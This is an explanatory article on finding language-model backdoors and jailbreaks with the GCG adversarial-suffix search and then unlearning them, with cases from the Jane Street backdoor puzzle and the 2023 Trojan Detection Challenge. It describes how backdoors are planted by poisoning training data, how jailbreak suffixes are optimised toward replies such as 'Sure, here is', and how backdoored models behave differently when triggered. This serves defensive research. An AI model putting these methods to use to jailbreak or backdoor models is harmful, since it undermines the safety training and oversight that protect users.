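# Using GCG adversarial suffixes to unlearn backdoors and jailbreaks in language models

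## What hidden triggers are and how training can remove them

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has trained into it and that appears only when the input contains a particular piece of text, called the trigger. Without the trigger the model answers normally, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. An attacker can plant one by publishing a doctored model for others to download, or by putting poisoned pages on the web where a developer will later collect training text. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study on scanning models for backdoors, describes both routes and adds that a well-meaning user may include poisoned data by accident. A jailbreak, which is an input that makes a safety-trained model comply with a request it would normally refuse, has a similar effect but a different origin.

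Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is an automatic search for strings that make a language model produce a chosen output. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a way to produce jailbreaks. A defender can run the same search to find strings that set off unwanted behaviour, then train the model to respond normally to them. This training is called trigger unlearning. Its main difficulty is that the search misses some strings, so the method is of little use unless the training also weakens those.

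### Tokens, loss and gradients

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For any sequence, it assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might assign 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write text, the program picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the input and repeats.

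The loss measures how badly the model predicted a given token. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token: about 0.82 if the next word turns out to be "all", and about 2.53 if it turns out to be "that". Over a longer output the probabilities multiply, so the losses add. For an input $x$ and an output $y^*$ of $H$ tokens,

$$L(x, y^*) = -\log p(y^* \mid x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(y^*_i \mid x, y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{i-1}).$$

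A gradient measures how the loss would change if each of the numbers used to compute it changed slightly. Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of values that determine its output, and each step shifts them slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data. The loss also depends on the input, so if the weights stay fixed, the gradient with respect to the input tokens roughly indicates which replacements would make $y^*$ more probable, and a trigger search uses this estimate as a guide.

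### A backdoor with a harmless payload

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted eight backdoors in open models from the Qwen and Llama families. One of them makes the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" after the words "Toska Meraki Tartle". To plant it, they cut passages of educational web text after 25 to 50 words, then added the trigger words and the sentence about Bob. They altered one in a hundred training passages this way. Fifty training steps were enough, or roughly 500 altered passages at their batch size.

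The three words are the planted trigger, the exact string the attacker used in training, and the sentence about Bob is the payload, the output that the trigger produces. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test inputs on which the trigger produces the payload. Bouger and colleagues measured it by appending the trigger to 1,000 fresh passages, generating 25 tokens after each, and counting the outputs that contained the exact sentence. A working backdoor has an ASR near 100 per cent and does not change the model's answers to prompts without the trigger. An owner would notice if those answers got worse, so Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, also reports the share of trigger-free prompts that the model answers correctly.

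A tester cannot realistically find the trigger by guessing. Khilar's example, "Quartz ledger:", is four tokens long. With a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, there are nearly six billion billion possible strings of that length, and the tester would not know the length either.

Bullwinkel and colleagues write the definition as a model with two modes. If $T$ is the trigger, $p^b$ the baseline behaviour and $p^t$ the attacker's target behaviour, then

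$$p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^t(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^b(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In real models, strings other than the exact trigger can also set off the payload. When the same researchers tried random fragments of a planted trigger on one small model, a single token set off the payload about half the time. An accidental trigger is a string that produces the behaviour even though nobody trained the model to respond to it. A search may well return one of these instead of the string the attacker chose.

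### Why one search serves for backdoors and jailbreaks

Someone has to put a backdoor into a model, whereas a jailbreak exploits a gap in safety training, which taught the model to refuse on the prompts it covered but did not carry over to some others. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), the image-classifier study from which trigger unlearning descends, similarly distinguishes attacks that require a change to the model from those that work on the model as it is. It also says that a trigger works on any input, while an adversarial attack works only on the image it was made for. This second distinction has not held up for language models. Zou and colleagues looked for a single adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that an attacker appends to a prompt, that would work across many different requests. An attack can also be both a backdoor and a jailbreak. The 2025 taxonomy of attacks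 from NIST, the US standards institute, notes that poisoned training data can install a phrase that acts as a universal jailbreak, which amounts to a backdoor that makes the model comply.

For the search itself, the origin of the weakness makes no difference. Given a set of prompts $x_j$ with desired outputs $y^*_j$, the task in both cases is to find a string $t$ that solves

$$\min_t \sum_j L(x_j \oplus t,\; y^*_j),$$

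where $\oplus$ means that the string joins the prompt. For the backdoor above, every $y^*_j$ is the sentence about Bob. For jailbreaks, Zou and colleagues used the opening words of an agreeable reply, starting with "Sure, here is", on the reasoning that a model which has begun to comply will probably carry on. They decided against a complete forbidden answer as the target because a request has many possible answers and the search would pursue only one of them.

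A trigger's origin also affects how its removal can be tested after training. A researcher who planted a trigger can check whether that exact string still works. A jailbreak has no planted string to test, so the defender can only measure how hard it has become to find another jailbreak.

### Unlearning a link, not a fact

Trigger unlearning removes the link between a trigger and its payload without removing knowledge from the model. A repaired model should still write "MY NAME IS BOB" if a user asks for those words, and a model that has learned to refuse in the presence of a jailbreak suffix may know as much about the forbidden subject as before. This differs from the usual meaning of machine unlearning, which NIST's glossary defines as selectively removing the influence of particular training data, for instance to remove unwanted knowledge or honour a deletion request. *Forgetting to Forget*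 (2025) describes the corresponding aim for language models as forgetting the designated knowledge while keeping the model useful.

In *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026) aim to make the model's output distribution for a text the same with or without the trigger. This is a stricter goal than making the attacker's intended output rare. In a classifier, training that only penalises the attacker's label shifts probability to the other labels, and the trigger may still distort the answer in a different way. They say their method does not formally guarantee that the backdoor is deleted, because training enforces the match only for the triggers available to it.

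### The loop

Applied to the Bob example, the method runs as follows.

1. The defender chooses the output to search for, here the sentence about Bob.
2. GCG searches for a string that makes the model produce that sentence after many different passages.
3. The defender judges the string. Does it work on passages that the search never used? Does it look like a planted trigger or an accidental one? A string that asks for the sentence in plain English is an instruction and needs no repair.
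4. The defender builds training data by inserting the string into clean passages and keeping each passage's original continuation.
5. The defender fine-tunes the model on these passages, mixed with unaltered text.
6. The defender tests the result by measuring the ASR of the string, of the planted trigger if anyone knows it, and of whatever a fresh search turns up, and checks that the model's ordinary abilities have survived.

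If the new search succeeds, the loop repeats from the second step. Adversarial training means doing this throughout training, so that each round uses inputs on which the current model fails.

Bouger and colleagues carried out the fourth and fifth steps with triggers they already knew. They put the trigger in one per cent of the passages, and 20 training steps were largely enough to suppress it. When they trained control models on the same kind of text without triggers, the backdoors stayed at full strength. More clean data will therefore not necessarily remove a backdoor. The 2024 study *Sleeper Agents* also found that backdoors could survive standard safety training.

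### The origin in image classifiers

NIST and the survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) credit *Neural Cleanse* with the first method for trigger inversion, which means reconstructing a trigger from the model without the poisoned training data. The method assumes that a backdoor creates a shortcut. Getting a model to classify every photograph of a stop or yield sign as a speed limit sign should take a large change to the images, but if the model has a backdoor, a small patch is enough.

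For each label $y_t$ that the classifier $f$ can output, Wang and colleagues searched for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which sets where and how strongly the pattern covers the image $x$:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \ell\big(y_t,\, f((1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta)\big) + \lambda |m|.$$

The first term rewards patches that force the label, and the second keeps them small. If one label's patch was far smaller than the rest, they suspected that label was the backdoor's target and treated its patch as the reconstructed trigger. They then trained the model for one pass on a tenth of the original training images (all of them for one small dataset), with the patch stamped on a fifth of these and the correct labels kept.

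The table shows the ASR (%) of the attacker's original trigger before and after this training, alongside two comparison runs by Wang and colleagues. In BadNets, the attacker plants a backdoor by poisoning training images. In the Trojan attack, they design a trigger to excite particular neurons and then retrain the model to respond to it.

| Model | Before | Trained on reconstructed trigger | Trained on original trigger | Trained on clean images only |
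|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, BadNets | 99.90 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 93.37 |
| Traffic signs, BadNets | 97.40 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 95.69 |
| YouTube faces, BadNets | 97.20 | 6.70 | 0.00 | 95.10 |
| PubFig faces, BadNets | 97.03 | 6.09 | 1.41 | 93.30 |
| Faces, Trojan Square | 99.90 | 3.70 | 0.00 | 10.91 |
| Faces, Trojan Watermark | 97.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Training with the reconstructed trigger removed the backdoors nearly as well as training with the original, and it lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 3.6 percentage points. The experiment leaves open how far a reconstructed trigger can differ from the planted one before the training stops working. In the two Trojan models, the reconstructed patch was several times smaller than the original and in a different place, but training on clean images alone almost removed the backdoor in those models. In the BadNets models, where clean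 images had almost no effect on the backdoor, the reconstructed patch closely resembled the original.

Wang and colleagues also planted nine triggers for one label, each a white square in a different position. One round of searching and training found and removed only one trigger, but three rounds brought the success rates of all nine below 5 per cent. This is encouraging, though triggers that differ only in position are an easy case.

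### What the defender must have

The loop first requires the model's weights and enough computing power to calculate gradients through them. A company can run it on its own model, and anyone can run it on a model with downloadable weights, but a customer who can only send prompts to a hosted service cannot. Gradients are also harder to use on text than on images, because a pixel can be made slightly brighter but a token can only be replaced with a different one. *Patronus* (2025), a later defence for language models, points out that converting words to numbers prevents the gradient from updating trigger words directly. Text searches such as GCG instead use the gradient to propose token swaps.

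The defender also needs some clean data. For a classifier, this means correctly labelled images, and for a language model, it means ordinary passages and prompts with good answers. The defender does not need the attacker's poisoned examples.

The last requirement is some idea of the payload, and it is the hardest to carry over from image classifiers to language models. A classifier has a finite list of labels, so *Neural Cleanse* could try them all, which took 5.2 hours for a face recogniser with 1,283 labels. A language model has no such list. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that inversion methods of this kind already struggle with vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, and a payload may be many tokens long. For jailbreaks, choosing a target is easy because the developer knows which requests the model ought to refuse and can search for inputs that produce the opening of a compliant reply.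 With a suspected backdoor, the defender has to guess the payload, and a search based on a wrong guess can find nothing even though the model is still compromised.

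## Searching for a trigger with Greedy Coordinate Gradient

After choosing a payload $y^*$, the defender searches for a string $t$ that makes the model produce it. GCG starts from a fixed-length string, such as random tokens or a row of exclamation marks, and replaces one token at a time for several hundred steps. Each replacement should lower the loss $L(x \oplus t,\, y^*)$, which is the negative log-probability of the payload given the prompt $x$ followed by $t$.

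The hard part is deciding which token to replace and what to replace it with. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 640,000 possible single-token swaps, too many to try at every step. GCG uses a gradient to pick out promising swaps, then runs the model on a random sample of them to find the one with the lowest loss.

### Ranking swaps with a gradient

A language model first converts each token to an embedding, a list of numbers that it looks up in a table. This lookup has no gradient. *ADAPT* (2026), a paper on prompt optimisation, explains that GCG instead represents each token as a one-hot vector, which has a one at the token's position in the vocabulary and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the same embedding as the lookup, and the multiplication has a gradient.

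The gradient has one entry for each token $v$ in the vocabulary at each position $i$ of the string. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, show that this entry is

$$g_{i,v} = \nabla_{e_i} L \cdot e_v,$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding now at position $i$ and $e_v$ is the embedding of $v$. If the loss behaved like a straight line, swapping in $v$ would change it by

$$\Delta L \approx \nabla_{e_i} L \cdot (e_v - e_i) = g_{i,v} - \nabla_{e_i} L \cdot e_i.$$

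The last term is the same for every $v$, so the tokens with the most negative entries at a position have the largest predicted fall in loss. A single backward pass, the computation that produces gradients, yields all 640,000 entries.

The loss is not linear, though, so the prediction is reliable only for small changes, and replacing one token with another may be a large change. Xu and colleagues also point out that the score mixes the direction of a swap with its size, so a distant token that lies partly in the wrong direction can outrank a nearer one that lies in the right direction.

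### One step of the search

GCG therefore treats the ranking as a source of suggestions. In the version that Zou and colleagues published, each step runs as follows.

1. Compute the gradient for the current string.
2. At each position, shortlist the $k$ tokens with the most negative entries.
3. Make $B$ copies of the string. In each copy, pick a position at random and replace its token with a random choice from that position's shortlist.
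4. Run the model forward on every copy and calculate its exact loss.
5. Keep the copy with the lowest loss as the new current string.

The search is greedy because it always takes the best copy, and "coordinate" refers to changing one position at a time. The best copy may still have a higher loss than the string it replaces, so implementations can keep a record of the best string so far.

A small invented example shows why the fourth step matters. Suppose that the vocabulary has five tokens and that each embedding is a single number: "red" is 0, "tin" is 1, "oak" is 2, "fog" is 3 and "jet" is 4. The suffix has three tokens, and the loss depends on a sum in which the middle token counts double:

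$$s = e_1 + 2e_2 + e_3, \qquad L = 0.1 + \frac{(s-6)^2}{10}.$$

The search starts at "tin red oak". This gives $s = 3$ and a loss of 1.0, so the payload has a probability of about 37 per cent. The loss falls by 0.6 for each unit added to $s$, at least to begin with. The gradient is therefore −0.6 at the two outer positions and −1.2 in the middle. With $k = 2$, the shortlist at every position is "jet" and "fog". Suppose that the random draw picks these four of the six shortlisted swaps:

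| Swap | Predicted change in loss | Exact loss after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Middle token to "jet" | −4.8 | 2.6 |
| Middle token to "fog" | −3.6 | 1.0 |
| First token to "jet" | −1.8 | 0.1 |
| Last token to "jet" | −1.2 | 0.2 |

Putting "jet" in the middle has the best predicted change in loss, but that change is impossible because it would make the loss negative. The swap actually overshoots, raising the sum to 11 and reducing the payload's probability to about 7 per cent. The forward passes show that this swap is worse, so GCG puts "jet" in the first position instead, which raises the probability to about 90 per cent.

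The exact check can only correct the ranking among the swaps that reach it. Changing the middle token to "tin" or "oak" would have lowered the loss to 0.2, but neither token was on the shortlist. An unlucky draw could also have missed the best swap.

### AutoPrompt and the 2023 results

Most of this procedure existed in AutoPrompt, a 2020 method by Shin and colleagues. AutoPrompt uses the same gradient and exact check, but it chooses one position before each step and tries replacements only there. If AutoPrompt had chosen the middle position in the example, neither shortlisted token would have lowered the loss. GCG spreads its candidates over all positions, so one bad shortlist matters less.

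Zou and colleagues found that this difference had a large effect. For each of 100 target strings, they searched for an input that would make the model write the string exactly. Every method had 20 tokens and 500 steps, and GCG and AutoPrompt both used $k = 256$ and $B = 512$. On Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, GCG succeeded on 88 strings and AutoPrompt on 25. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG succeeded on 57 and AutoPrompt on 3. Two other methods, PEZ and GBDA, failed on every string for both models. GBDA uses a continuous relaxation, searching over blends of tokens that must be turned into real tokens at the end.

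These are results on small models from 2023, and the method has changed considerably since. But they show that the search can force a model to produce a particular sentence, which is what a defender with a suspected payload needs.

### One string for many prompts

The universal version of GCG searches for a string that works across a set of prompts. It sums the prompts' gradients to make the shortlists and their losses to choose the best candidate. Before summing the gradients, Zou and colleagues scaled them so that no single prompt could dominate. They also got better results by starting with one prompt and adding another only when the current string worked on all the earlier ones.

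They optimised one suffix on 25 requests and tested it on 100 new ones. On Llama-2-7B-Chat it succeeded on 88 per cent of the original requests and 84 per cent of the new ones, while AutoPrompt's suffix succeeded on 36 and 35 per cent. The small drop on new requests suggests that the suffix was not merely fitted to the original 25.

### What the search costs

The shortlists in the 2023 setting contain 5,120 swaps, 256 for each of the 20 positions. At each step, GCG draws 512 candidates from them, less than 0.1% of the 640,000 possible swaps. A full run of 500 steps evaluates 256,000 candidates, less than half the number needed to check every possible swap for a single step.

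Forward passes use most of this compute. Testing the 512 candidates on 25 prompts takes 12,800 evaluations per step. R2D2, a form of adversarial training that uses GCG, has to run such evaluations throughout training.

A defender can save computation by approximating the gradient that GCG uses to propose candidates, because the final choice among them still uses the true loss. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) does this by replacing GCG's backward pass with a linear map that predicts the gradient from values a forward pass already produces.

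### Later variants

Researchers have since altered almost every part of the algorithm. Two variants appeared in 2025. MAC adds momentum, averaging gradients over several steps to make the ranking less erratic. I-GCG changes several tokens at once, varies the target text and starts hard searches from strings that worked in easier ones. Xu and colleagues' method, TAO-Attack, first selects tokens that lie in the right direction and then accounts for how large a step each would make. In their comparison, plain GCG succeeded on about half of the test requests for Llama-2-7B-Chat, while I-GCG and TAO-Attack succeeded on all of them.

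Such rankings depend on the test. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, required a single suffix to work across a whole test set. I-GCG then did worse than plain GCG on the same Llama model, with a success rate of 29.8 per cent compared with 43.7 per cent. A defender looking for a trigger that works everywhere has a task closer to this second test.

Xiao and colleagues also replaced one long search with several short ones. A greedy search follows a single string and discards everything else it has tried, so a poor early choice can spoil the rest of the run. They ran ten searches of 30 steps each, kept the four most promising strings and continued each for another 50 steps. The total was still 500 steps, but GCG's success rate rose from 43.7 to 78.7 per cent. Part of the gain came from how they chose which strings to keep. The average loss over many prompts can keep falling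 as the easy prompts improve, even when the hard ones don't, so they gave extra weight to the prompts with the highest losses.

*Claudini* (2026) gave AI agents the code for more than 30 existing methods and let them write, test and revise new ones. One harmless test was to find 15 tokens that make a model output ten randomly chosen tokens. With the same computing budget for every method, the best new method reached about a tenth of the loss of the best existing one, even after automatic tuning of the existing methods. Most of the improvement came from combining known tricks and adjusting settings. An agent that started with only GCG did far worse than one that started with the full set of methods.

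A defender who runs a strong search for a short payload may find a string that produces it even in a model with no backdoor. In one run, the search brought the loss on a random target down to 0.12, although nobody had trained the model to produce those tokens. In principle, a string longer than the target can always succeed, since it can include an instruction to repeat the target.

### Choices that affect the result

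The target text should be long enough to identify the payload. Zou and colleagues warn against targeting only the first token of a reply, because the search may then find a string that replaces the user's request with an easier one. For example, appending "Nevermind, tell me a joke" would make "Sure" a likely first word without producing what the attacker wanted.

Long targets cause a different problem. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes one entry in a 2026 puzzle contest. The entrants suspected that a model's payload was the word "REF" repeated without end, so they tried a target of 100 repetitions. The loss for each token assumes that the model has already written all the earlier tokens. After a few repetitions, another "REF" is easy to predict, so the average loss can be low even if the model would never write the first one. Cutting the target to 10–20 tokens fixed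 this, and once the model had started repeating itself, it usually continued.

Changing the objective is another way to deal with weak points in a target. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, note that the standard loss treats an improvement in any token as equally valuable. If the program always picks the most probable token, a single failure sends the rest of the output off course, so the least likely token deserves the most attention. They replaced the sum of the token losses $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_H$ with a function known as mellowmax:

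$$\mathrm{mm}_\omega(\ell_1,\dots,\ell_H) = \frac{1}{\omega}\log\left(\frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} e^{\omega \ell_i}\right).$$

Mellowmax is nearly the average token loss when $\omega$ is close to zero, and nearly the highest when $\omega$ is large. For example, with a payload of four tokens, one string might give a loss of 0.5 on every token, while another gives 0.05 on three tokens and 1.85 on the last. Both add up to 2.0, so the standard loss is the same for both. A loss of 0.5 means a probability of 61 per cent, which guarantees that the program picks each token. A loss of 1.85 means a probability of only 16 per cent, so the second string will probably fail on the last token. With $\omega = 5$, mellowmax gives 0.5 for the first string and about 1.57 for the second.

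Straznickas and colleagues used this objective in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge. Their searches found strings that produced every payload, but no team's strings resembled the planted triggers much more than random text would. Tuning GCG's settings cut the average time to force an output from 120 seconds to 17 on one A100 graphics processor. They also found that a search went much faster when it began from a known trigger for a different payload instead of random tokens, and occasionally it finished within three steps. They had no firm explanation for this, but a defender who has already recovered one trigger from a model could start from it when searching for others.

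A longer string gives the search more ways to reach a low loss, but makes it easier to find a string unrelated to the planted trigger. The string's position matters too. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) ran GCG on five chat models with the tokens either before or after the request. Neither position was consistently better. Putting the tokens first raised the success rate from 45 to 60 per cent on a Qwen model but lowered it from 94 to 71 per cent on a Mistral model. Moving a finished string could also help. On Vicuna, strings optimised as prefixes worked on 83 per cent of requests when tested as prefixes, and on 99 per cent when a success in either position counted. A defender who tests a string in only one position may wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

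GCG searches over token numbers, so it can find a sequence that the tokeniser would not produce from typed text. If the search puts "back" next to "door", for instance, the tokeniser may read them as the single token "backdoor", and the model then receives an input that GCG never tested. Other tokens stand for incomplete characters and do not survive conversion to text. The puzzle paper excluded about 2 per cent of a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens for this reason. It also converted each candidate to text and back, and rejected it if the tokens changed. A string that fails this check is a poor training example for unlearning unless the defender inserts the tokens directly.

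The search can also overfit, producing a string that works under the conditions of the search but fails elsewhere. Using many prompts and holding some out for testing both help. Running the search longer does not necessarily help. When Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix on four models and tested it on others, its success rate on the other models rose during the first half of the run and then declined, although the loss on the original four was still falling.

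### A worked case: the Jane Street puzzle

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street challenged the public to find the backdoors in three altered versions of DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters. It also provided a 7-billion-parameter warm-up model based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Entrants could download the weights and compare them with those of the original models, but they knew neither the triggers nor the payloads. The task was therefore closer to a real investigation than the 2023 challenge, which supplied a full list of payloads.

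*Uncovering Hidden Triggers* first sent the models random prompts, which revealed nothing. It then looked for the payload of the warm-up model, which differed from the original only in its feed-forward layers, one of the two main kinds of layer in a language model. The paper multiplied those differences by a constant, gave the model an empty prompt and read the output. At some settings the model kept reciting the golden ratio in words. Another entrant's write-up, *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, got the same result with a multiplier of about 5. When *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* raised the multiplier to 10, the output was mostly gibberish. The paper checked its finding by comparing the altered and original models' probabilities for each next token, which again led to the golden ratio.

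Once they had a payload, they could run GCG. They used the target "one point six one eight zero three three nine" and tried strings of different lengths.

| Length in tokens | Loss | String found | Produces the payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | `_PI` | No |
| 2 | 0.041 | `(pi extraordinarily` | Yes |
| 3 | 0.015 | `Pi _one` | Yes |
| 5 | 0.005 | `pi […] Micro trillion digit` | Yes |
| 8 | 0.002 | `@ pi memory after million positions {"` | Yes |

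The loss fell with every increase in string length, but two tokens were already enough. Every string contained some form of "pi", even though the searches started from random tokens. This is a strong clue about the trigger, and it isn't visible in the loss figures alone.

The strings worked when they were the whole message but were less reliable when placed before an ordinary question, such as one about the capital of France. The search was therefore repeated with various questions after the string, and the best strings were chosen by their loss on questions the search had not used. Two of the resulting strings worked on new questions. Both still contained "pi", along with words such as "digit" and "one".

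Jane Street has since published the trigger it planted in this model. It was the first 15 digits of pi, according to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, another entrant's account that summarises the firm's update. The firm said the backdoor was broader than it had intended and often responded to general mentions of pi. About 15 people found it. GCG had led the authors to pi but had not returned the digits.

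The planted trigger may not work well. In *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support*, a discussion thread that Jane Street's ricsonc opened, a participant reports testing pi to various lengths, including 15 digits, under two system prompts. The payload never appeared when the model always output its most probable token, and it appeared in only 8 of about 1,200 randomly sampled replies. Casual mentions of pi triggered the payload more readily. This is one person's test, and the thread contains no reply from the firm. If it is right, the accidental triggers in this model are stronger than the planted one, and there is no reason to expect a search that minimises the loss to end up at the planted one.

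### From 7 billion to 671 billion parameters

The large models were much harder. Their alterations were in the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, and exaggerating all the alterations at once produced passages in assorted languages. The researchers ran GCG on some of these outputs, but it often failed to converge. They made progress by exaggerating only some of the altered components. The third model then produced "REF" in 40 per cent of its outputs, often repeatedly. The same method gave "ODE" for the first model and "Secret" for the second, and the researchers guessed that each payload was endless repetition of the word.

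To search models of this size, they wrote software that split the weights among several processors and still let gradients pass through. A run of 300 steps, with four questions and 128 candidates per step, took less than an hour and used about 154,000 evaluations, fewer than a standard 2023 run on a model a hundredth of the size. They also varied the system prompt, let the string grow or shrink, sometimes changed several tokens at once, averaged gradients over steps, and occasionally accepted a slightly worse string to avoid getting stuck. The searches produced a string for each model. Unlike the warm-up strings, these were mostly unrelated fragments in several languages, with the suspected payload word or a piece of it mixed in.

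A strong search can force a model to say things that nobody planted, so the researchers ran controls. They swapped the payloads between models, for example by searching the first model for a string that produced "Secret", and could not reach a comparable loss. In the original DeepSeek-V3, they found no string that reliably produced any of the payloads. They also applied the full procedure to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, treating its ordinary instruction training as the suspicious alteration, and found no coherent payload and no string that worked across questions.

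These tests make it likely that the strings exploited something Jane Street's training had put into each model. They cannot show that it was the intended backdoor, because fine-tuning can also have side effects specific to one model. A failed control search is also weaker evidence when the search method is weaker. *Claudini*'s agents improved greatly on existing methods, so GCG may have missed a string that works on the original model.

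The authors found "REF" the most convincing because three separate methods had pointed to it. They were less sure of "ODE" and "Secret". An analysis of the altered weights had suggested clean energy for the first model and formal mathematics for the second, and neither theme had any obvious connection to the payload the authors had chosen.

The doubts about "ODE" were justified. *My attempt* reports that, according to Jane Street's update, the first model's trigger is a starting board for Conway's Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of live and dead cells, written with the letter O and full stops. Given such a board, the model computes the next state. Three people found the full trigger and behaviour. Nobody fully identified the backdoor in the second or third model, and *My attempt* does not give the answers for those two, so "Secret" and "REF" remain unconfirmed. Jane Street also listed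 some false leads that entrants had reported, including German text from the third model, which *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* also mentions.

*Looking for backdoors* found the Game of Life trigger without GCG, after failing to get greedy search to work. It looked for the tokens that the first model's altered weights would respond to most strongly. Many of these tokens contained an O or a full stop, and Google's Gemini model suggested the game when given a list of them.

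GCG would have had difficulty here even with unlimited computing power, because this backdoor has no fixed payload to use as the target. The correct output depends on the board. A defender could have used the correct output for one board as the target, but only after guessing what the backdoor did. They would also have had no reason to expect that training the model to ignore the string found for "ODE" would remove the Game of Life behaviour.

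## Deciding whether the string found is the planted trigger

GCG produced strings that set off the suspected payloads in Jane Street's large models, but the researchers could not tell whether those strings were related to the backdoors the firm had planted. Anyone who runs GCG on a suspect model faces the same problem. The next step in the loop is to train the model to ignore the string. If the string works only by accident, that training may leave the planted trigger working, and a defender who tests only the string they found will wrongly conclude that the repair succeeded.

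### What a low loss leaves open

An accidental trigger and a planted one can have exactly the same loss, because the loss does not depend on how the model came to respond to a string. In the invented model with a five-token vocabulary, for example, GCG moved from "tin red oak" to "jet red oak", which brought the sum to 6 and the loss to its minimum of 0.1. Of the 125 possible three-token strings, 12 have a sum of 6. One of these is "fog tin tin", which has no token in common with "jet red oak". If an attacker had planted "fog tin tin", the search would still have ended at "jet red oak", because no further swap could have lowered the loss. A different starting string or random draw could have led to any of the other 11.

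In a real model, the planted trigger may not be among the strings with the lowest loss. Poisoned training lowers the loss on the trigger until the payload appears reliably, after which the gradient is small and the loss hardly falls. Ordinary poisoning doesn't compare the trigger with other strings that might work, so some of them can end up with a lower loss.

A string that activates the backdoor may be only a close variant of the planted trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested fragments of a five-token trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. Their Llama-3.1-8B models responded at high rates to fragments with three or more of the tokens, and one small Gemma model needed only a vertical bar. The Phi-4-mini models were more selective. Neither model size nor fine-tuning method clearly explained the differences. Khilar suspects that training in one trigger usually makes its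 near-variants work too, in which case recovering the exact string may be an ill-posed goal.

### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

The Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the NeurIPS 2023 conference, tested trigger recovery on a large scale. Its organisers took two open Pythia models, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and planted 1,000 triggers in each, ten for each of 100 payloads. One trigger was "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap.", and its payload was a system command that no model would naturally write after that sentence. Entrants received the weights of the altered and original models, the full list of payloads, and the triggers for 20 of the payloads. They had to find the other 800 triggers. According to Suri's *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*, there were 26 entrants for the smaller model and 16 for the larger.

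Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe the two scores that decided the ranking. The reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR) measured how closely the model's output matched the payload when it received a submitted string. Recall measured how closely the submitted strings matched the planted triggers. Both relied on BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for the overlap in short word sequences between two texts. For a payload with planted triggers $Y$ and submitted strings $X$,

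$$\text{Recall} = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y}\; \max_{x \in X}\; \text{BLEU}(x, y),$$

so each planted trigger counts only its closest match among the submissions. The organisers then averaged this over the payloads.

The table gives the results. UAT and ARCA are older gradient-guided searches related to GCG.

| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
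| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, standard version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |
| Random sentences in the style of the known triggers | 0.14–0.17 | – |

Better settings and a better objective raised GCG's REASR from 0.068 to 0.987, but its recall rose only to 0.167, which random sentences can match through chance overlaps. Straznickas and colleagues, who won on the smaller model and elicited every payload, put the recall of random guesses at about 0.14 to 0.16. No entrant scored above 0.17. Standard GCG did worse than random sentences, presumably because optimised strings are mostly gibberish and share few word sequences with English.

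Each payload had ten planted triggers, but these searches still ended at other strings. To see why, Straznickas and colleagues started GCG at planted triggers that the organisers had revealed. If a planted trigger is a local optimum, meaning that no nearby string does better, the search should stay there. It stayed at about 33 per cent of the triggers in the final version of the smaller model, but at only 5.5 per cent in the version that the organisers had released for the development phase. Fifty steps of GCG lowered the loss by 30 per cent in the final model and by 70 per cent in the development model. If a search moves away from a planted trigger even when it starts there, it has little chance of finding that trigger from random tokens. The team tried several changes to the objective that might favour planted triggers, but none worked.

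They suggest using this test to measure how tightly an attacker has inserted a trigger. A trigger is tight if it is a local optimum and its payload is hard to produce by searching from random tokens. The final models were tighter than the development models in both respects. The team attributes this to a form of adversarial training that the organisers used to make triggers harder to find with PEZ and GCG. *TDC 2023 Update* (Mazeika, 2023), a notice to entrants from one of the organisers, describes the final models as "trained to have fewer negative examples", which presumably means fewer accidental triggers, and warns that REASR may fall. The final models also had new triggers and payloads, so the comparison with the development models is not a controlled experiment.

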